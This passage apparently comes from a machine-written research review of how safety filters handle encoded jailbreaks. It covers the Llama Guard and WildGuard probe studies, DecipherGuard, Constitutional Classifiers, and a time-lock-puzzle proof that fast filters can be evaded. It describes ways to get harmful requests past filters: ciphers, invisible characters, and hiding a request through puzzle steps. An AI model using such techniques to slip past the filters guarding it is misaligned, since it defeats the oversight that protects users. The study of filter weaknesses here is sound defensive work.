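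They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of 19 encodings. If the probe still separated the two groups, the filter had apparently recovered some of the prompts' meaning.

By an ordinary significance test, this worked for 17 of the 19 encodings on Llama Guard and 12 on WildGuard. Most of these results disappeared when the researchers added controls.

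- **Length.** The harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74. Longer prompts generally stay longer when encoded, so the probe could score well by picking up length alone. Allowing for this left 6 encodings on Llama Guard and 7 on WildGuard.
- **Unreadable codes.** The models that the filters were built from couldn't decode some of the encodings at all, so the filters presumably couldn't either. The researchers measured how well the probe seemed to do on these and required the other encodings to beat that level clearly. This left 4 on each filter.
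- **Familiar prompts.** The encoded prompts were the same ones that the researchers had used to fit the probe, so it might have been recognizing individual prompts. They fitted it again on half the prompts and tested it on encoded versions of the other half. This left 3 and 4.

The largest apparent finding also disappeared. Llama Guard had seemed to understand 77 of 100 harmful prompts in one Caesar cipher while blocking none of them, but the model it was built from couldn't decode that cipher at all.

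A separate check on the wording around the encoded text removed one more encoding from WildGuard's list. WildGuard had blocked 25 of 100 harmful prompts in that encoding, but it blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain-text prompts surrounded by the same wording.

That left three encodings for each filter: look-alike characters, invisible characters, and reversed word order, which served as a comparison because the words stay readable. With invisible characters, Llama Guard blocked 83 of 100 harmful prompts and WildGuard blocked 71. According to the probe, another 8 per 100 for Llama Guard and 7 for WildGuard registered as harmful inside the filter but got through. These figures were 17 and 23 before the control for familiar prompts. With look-alike characters, the corresponding figures were too close to zero to be reliable.

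Zhang, Feng and colleagues treat their figures of 8 for Llama Guard and 7 for WildGuard as minimums, because a probe fitted on fewer prompts is likely to miss some cases. But their counting method could also make the figures too high. They counted a harmful prompt as registered if its probe score was higher than the scores of 75% of the harmless prompts in the same encoding, a standard that a quarter of the harmless prompts would also meet. If the filters had picked up nothing from the prompts they missed, about 4 of Llama Guard's 17 misses and 7 of WildGuard's 29 would still have counted. So there is some evidence that Llama Guard failed to act on content it had picked up, but very little that WildGuard did.

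Neither filter blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful prompts in any of the 12 true ciphers and number codes, which included Base64, ROT13 and Morse. Most likely, the filters couldn't read these encodings, since the models they were built from could decode only 7 and 5 of the 19 encodings even partly. The probe can't confirm this because it detects only content that appears in a weighted sum of the numbers at the layers and positions the researchers examined, and a filter might hold the meaning in a more complicated form. Zhang, Feng and colleagues therefore recorded the ciphers as unmeasured.

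They found little sign that either filter blocked prompts just for looking encoded. Trained filters of this kind mostly let ciphers through, unlike Huang and colleagues' Haiku filter, which blocked almost everything. A company that switched from a trained filter to one like Huang and colleagues' could see the success rate of attacks fall to zero even if the new filter was no better at recognizing harm.

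### Decoding before classification

The obvious remedy for a filter that can't read a code is to decode the text first. DecipherGuard does this with ordinary software. If a message is valid Base64, the software decodes it, and if the message is in Zulu, the software translates it into English. Otherwise it tries every Caesar shift until the result looks like English. DecipherGuard then passes the text to a version of Llama Guard 3 that Yang and colleagues had trained further on jailbreaks.

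The filter blocked 99% of harmful requests in Base64, up from 3%, 85% in the Caesar cipher, up from 5%, and 76% in Zulu, up from 33%. Its false alarm rate on 2,000 ordinary requests in English rose only from 0.13% to 1.12%.

Decoding may not be the main reason the system works, though. The researchers tested ten kinds of jailbreak, only three of which used a code or another language. The table shows the average share that each part of the system blocked on its own across all ten kinds.

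| Version of the filter | Jailbreaks blocked |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.65% |
| With decoding | 76.23% |
| With extra training | 92.31% |
| With both | 94.05% |

The version with extra training but no decoding must have blocked at least 74% of the encoded and Zulu requests on average to reach 92.31%, even if it blocked every request of the other seven kinds. A small amount of extra training could hardly have taught it to read Base64 that well. The training covered all ten kinds of jailbreak but used only harmful examples, so the filter may have learned to treat Base64, Caesar ciphers and Zulu as unsafe in themselves. If so, it could also block harmless requests from Zulu speakers. The false-alarm test wouldn't reveal this because all its harmless requests were in plain English, a limitation Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

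DecipherGuard also handles only the forms its designers listed. A more general approach is to have the protected model do the decoding, so that a small filter can benefit from the larger model's reading ability. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, tested this on two open models that accept both text and images. They used eleven attacks. Five encoded the request as text, for example in Base64 or program code, and six put it in an image. The model transcribed any image, restated the request in plain language, and passed the result to a filter.

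For the images, the main benefit came from transcription. Filters that accept only text blocked none of the requests in images, because they never received them, but blocked 67% to 90% when given a transcription. Transcription also led the filters to block more of the harmless requests, by amounts that varied widely. Llama Guard 3 blocked 70 percentage points more of the harmful image requests and 9 points more of the harmless ones, while WildGuard blocked 84 points more of the harmful requests and 69 points more of the harmless ones.

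The researchers counted a request as successful if any of the eleven attacks worked, since an attacker can try them all. The table shows results for two of the five filters on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small Alibaba model. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then the share of harmless requests refused.

| Defence | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 89% / 25.8% | 89% / 25.8% |
| Filter alone | 77% / 48.2% | 66% / 29.0% |
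| Filter checks the restated request | 68% / 62.3% | 78% / 33.2% |
| Filter also checks the text before restating | 43% / 83.3% | 49% / 35.5% |

The harmless requests came from a benchmark designed to provoke refusals, so ordinary users would see much lower refusal rates. The comparisons between rows are more informative than the rates themselves.

Restating the request made Llama Guard 3 less effective overall. It blocked more than 90% of the requests disguised as program code, but at most about 20% after the model restated them in ordinary prose. The restatement apparently lost details the filter relied on. Checking the text both before and after restating lowered attack success for all five filters but also led to more refusals of harmless requests.

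Across both models and all five filters, no combination cut attack success to 40% without refusing at least 70% of the harmless requests. In one test, adding a different kind of defence cut attack success to 30%, but the system refused 84% of harmless requests. These results come from small open models and filters, and a company could probably do better with filters trained on its own data.

### Filters in commercial use

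Anthropic reports a far better balance for its own filters, which cover a much narrower subject, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or about one conversation in 2,000.

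The first version used one filter for requests and another for replies. The reply filter could miss harmful replies that used innocent words in place of sensitive ones, because such replies may make sense only alongside the request. The researchers replaced both filters with one that reads the reply in the context of the request. In tests by people paid to find weaknesses, the old design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries and the new one had 2 in 226,000. The failure rate roughly halved, but with so few failures, chance could easily explain the difference.

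Checking every exchange with a larger filter took about 50% more computation than the old design. To reduce this, Anthropic now checks every exchange with a probe on the protected model's internal activity. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger check, which combines a probe with a separate filter. This cut the computation to less than a fortieth of what the larger filter needed. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

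These results suggest that a filter doesn't have to match the model in general ability. In an intermediate version of the system, the stronger filter was a trained version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than the Claude Opus 4 it protected. A smaller model can apparently do well if its developer trains it to recognize only one subject.

Zhu and colleagues tested their collection of jailbreaks against Anthropic's deployed filter, using harmful biology requests. The filter caught most of the ciphers, and the harder ones that often got through reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. So the filter helps even when it can't read every cipher, because it pushes attackers toward ciphers that make the answers worse. This benefit may shrink as models improve, since stronger models lose less accuracy when they use ciphers.

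It is also hard to tell from the 0.05% figure how often the filters block harmless encoded requests. Cunningham and colleagues mention that Anthropic trains its filters to block some ciphers. Encoded messages probably make up a tiny share of traffic, so a filter could block most of the harmless ones with hardly any effect on the overall rate. A separate test with Base64, ROT13 and puzzle ciphers would show how often the filters block people's harmless messages.

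Running several filters together might catch more attacks. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly every kind of jailbreak it tested could be detected by at least one filter. But a company doesn't know in advance which filter will catch a given attack, and if it runs them all, their false alarms add up.

Probes on the protected model should be able to use whatever the model understands, but they seem to work less well on ciphers than on human languages. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. Its average accuracy was 86% across 53 human languages and 73% across 20 encodings. In the middle layers, the model represented an English sentence and its translation in similar ways, but the match between a sentence and its encoded form was much weaker. A model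 that has to decode a cipher letter by letter may not represent the meaning clearly until it has written the text out, so a probe would need to keep checking while the model works on its reply.

### A proof about fast filters

Experiments can show only that particular filters fail, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a more general limit in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. If time-lock puzzles exist, then for some models, no input filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt without also blocking harmless ones.

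A time-lock puzzle hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computing. Some of these puzzles use repeated squaring. For example, the solver might start with 2 and square it four times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time.

| Step | Square | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2² = 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4² = 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 16² = 256 | 25 |
| 4 | 25² = 625 | 9 |

The answer is 9. Each step needs the result of the one before, so using more computers at once doesn't help. A real puzzle might need billions of steps.

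The puzzle's maker has a shortcut because they know that 77 is 7 × 11. When the powers of 2 are divided by 77, their remainders repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 powers. After a thousand squarings, the exponent is 2^1000, which has 302 digits. But that number leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 60, so the answer is the same as for 2^16, which is 9 again.

With a number as small as 77, anyone could find the factors or notice that the results repeat every four steps. Real puzzles use the product of two secret prime numbers, each hundreds of digits long. As far as cryptographers know, someone who doesn't know the two primes has to do all the squarings.

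The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful request inside an innocent-looking prompt.

1. The attacker makes a puzzle quickly, using the shortcut, and encrypts the request with the puzzle's answer as the key.
2. The attacker converts the puzzle and the encrypted request into digits that look random.
3. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose its words. The attacker has one write an innocent prompt using these digits instead, and the result reads like any other innocent prompt.
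4. The target model works out the digits from the wording, does the squarings, decrypts the request and answers it.

A filter without enough time to do the squarings can't tell this prompt from an innocent one. If it could, it could also tell the puzzle from random digits, which the assumptions rule out. It must therefore let both prompts through or block both.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that time-lock puzzles exist and that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes that innocent prompts are varied, that the filter must let nearly all of them through, and that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings while the model is in use.

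The proof also requires the filter to be much faster than the model. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, a revised version of the paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) explain that if the model needs *t* steps to solve the puzzle, the proof usually covers filters limited to *t*^ε steps, for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε were one half, a puzzle that takes the model a million steps would defeat a filter limited to a thousand. But the proof wouldn't guarantee that a filter with a tenth of the model's computing budget would fail.

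The strongest assumption is that the model behaves as in step 4. Ordinary language models don't search a prompt's wording for hidden random digits and then carry out millions of squarings. Ball and colleagues constructed a model that does this for their proof, and they describe its behavior as contrived. But they argue that a filter imposed from outside should work for every possible model, and that weaknesses in cryptography that once seemed artificial have led to real thefts. This is a good argument for a regulator who has to trust a filter around a model they can't inspect, but it matters less to a company that trained the model itself and has no reason to build in such behavior.

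Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as applying to any system that relies on filters. That goes further than the theorem, which shows that such models can exist but not that any model in use today is one.

Ball and colleagues also proved that an output filter can miss harmful replies even if it runs for longer than the model, but only if neither the filter nor the model can work out the harm from the text. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of customer. This result has little bearing on most encoded jailbreaks, where the user wants an answer they can understand. An output filter can read that answer too, unless it is also in code.

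### Ordinary codes

The theorem doesn't settle whether a small filter can handle ordinary codes such as Base64 and Caesar ciphers. A simple program can decode these almost instantly, so when a small filter fails on them, it lacks a skill or the right training rather than computing time.

Ball and colleagues' experiments illustrate this difference. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of their jailbreak prompts without a cipher and 88% in a Caesar cipher. They present this as practical support for the theory, and it does show that the filter was worse than many current models at reading the cipher. But the filter could have caught many more of those prompts if a program had first tried all 25 shifts, adding almost nothing to the running time.

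Invented codes are harder for a filter, even though decoding them also takes little computing. The key is often in the prompt, but a user can describe it in more ways than a fixed program can anticipate, so the filter has to understand the explanation, find the encoded text and apply the rule. This need for understanding is closer to what Wei and colleagues meant by parity, which was about sophistication more than speed. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers inspired by the theorem got past the safeguards of several commercial chatbots with a substitution cipher and no time-lock puzzle.

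In the revised paper, Ball and colleagues conclude that effective filtering needs access to the model's internal workings and about as much computing as the model itself. For ordinary codes, access may matter more than computing. Anthropic's probes need little computing because they reuse calculations the model has already done. The theorem covers filters outside the model, so it doesn't apply to them. If the model decodes a request while preparing its answer, a probe could in principle detect the harm at that point. OMNIGUARD's lower accuracy on ciphers suggests that developers would have to train and test probes specifically on codes. They would also need to check how often those probes block harmless messages.
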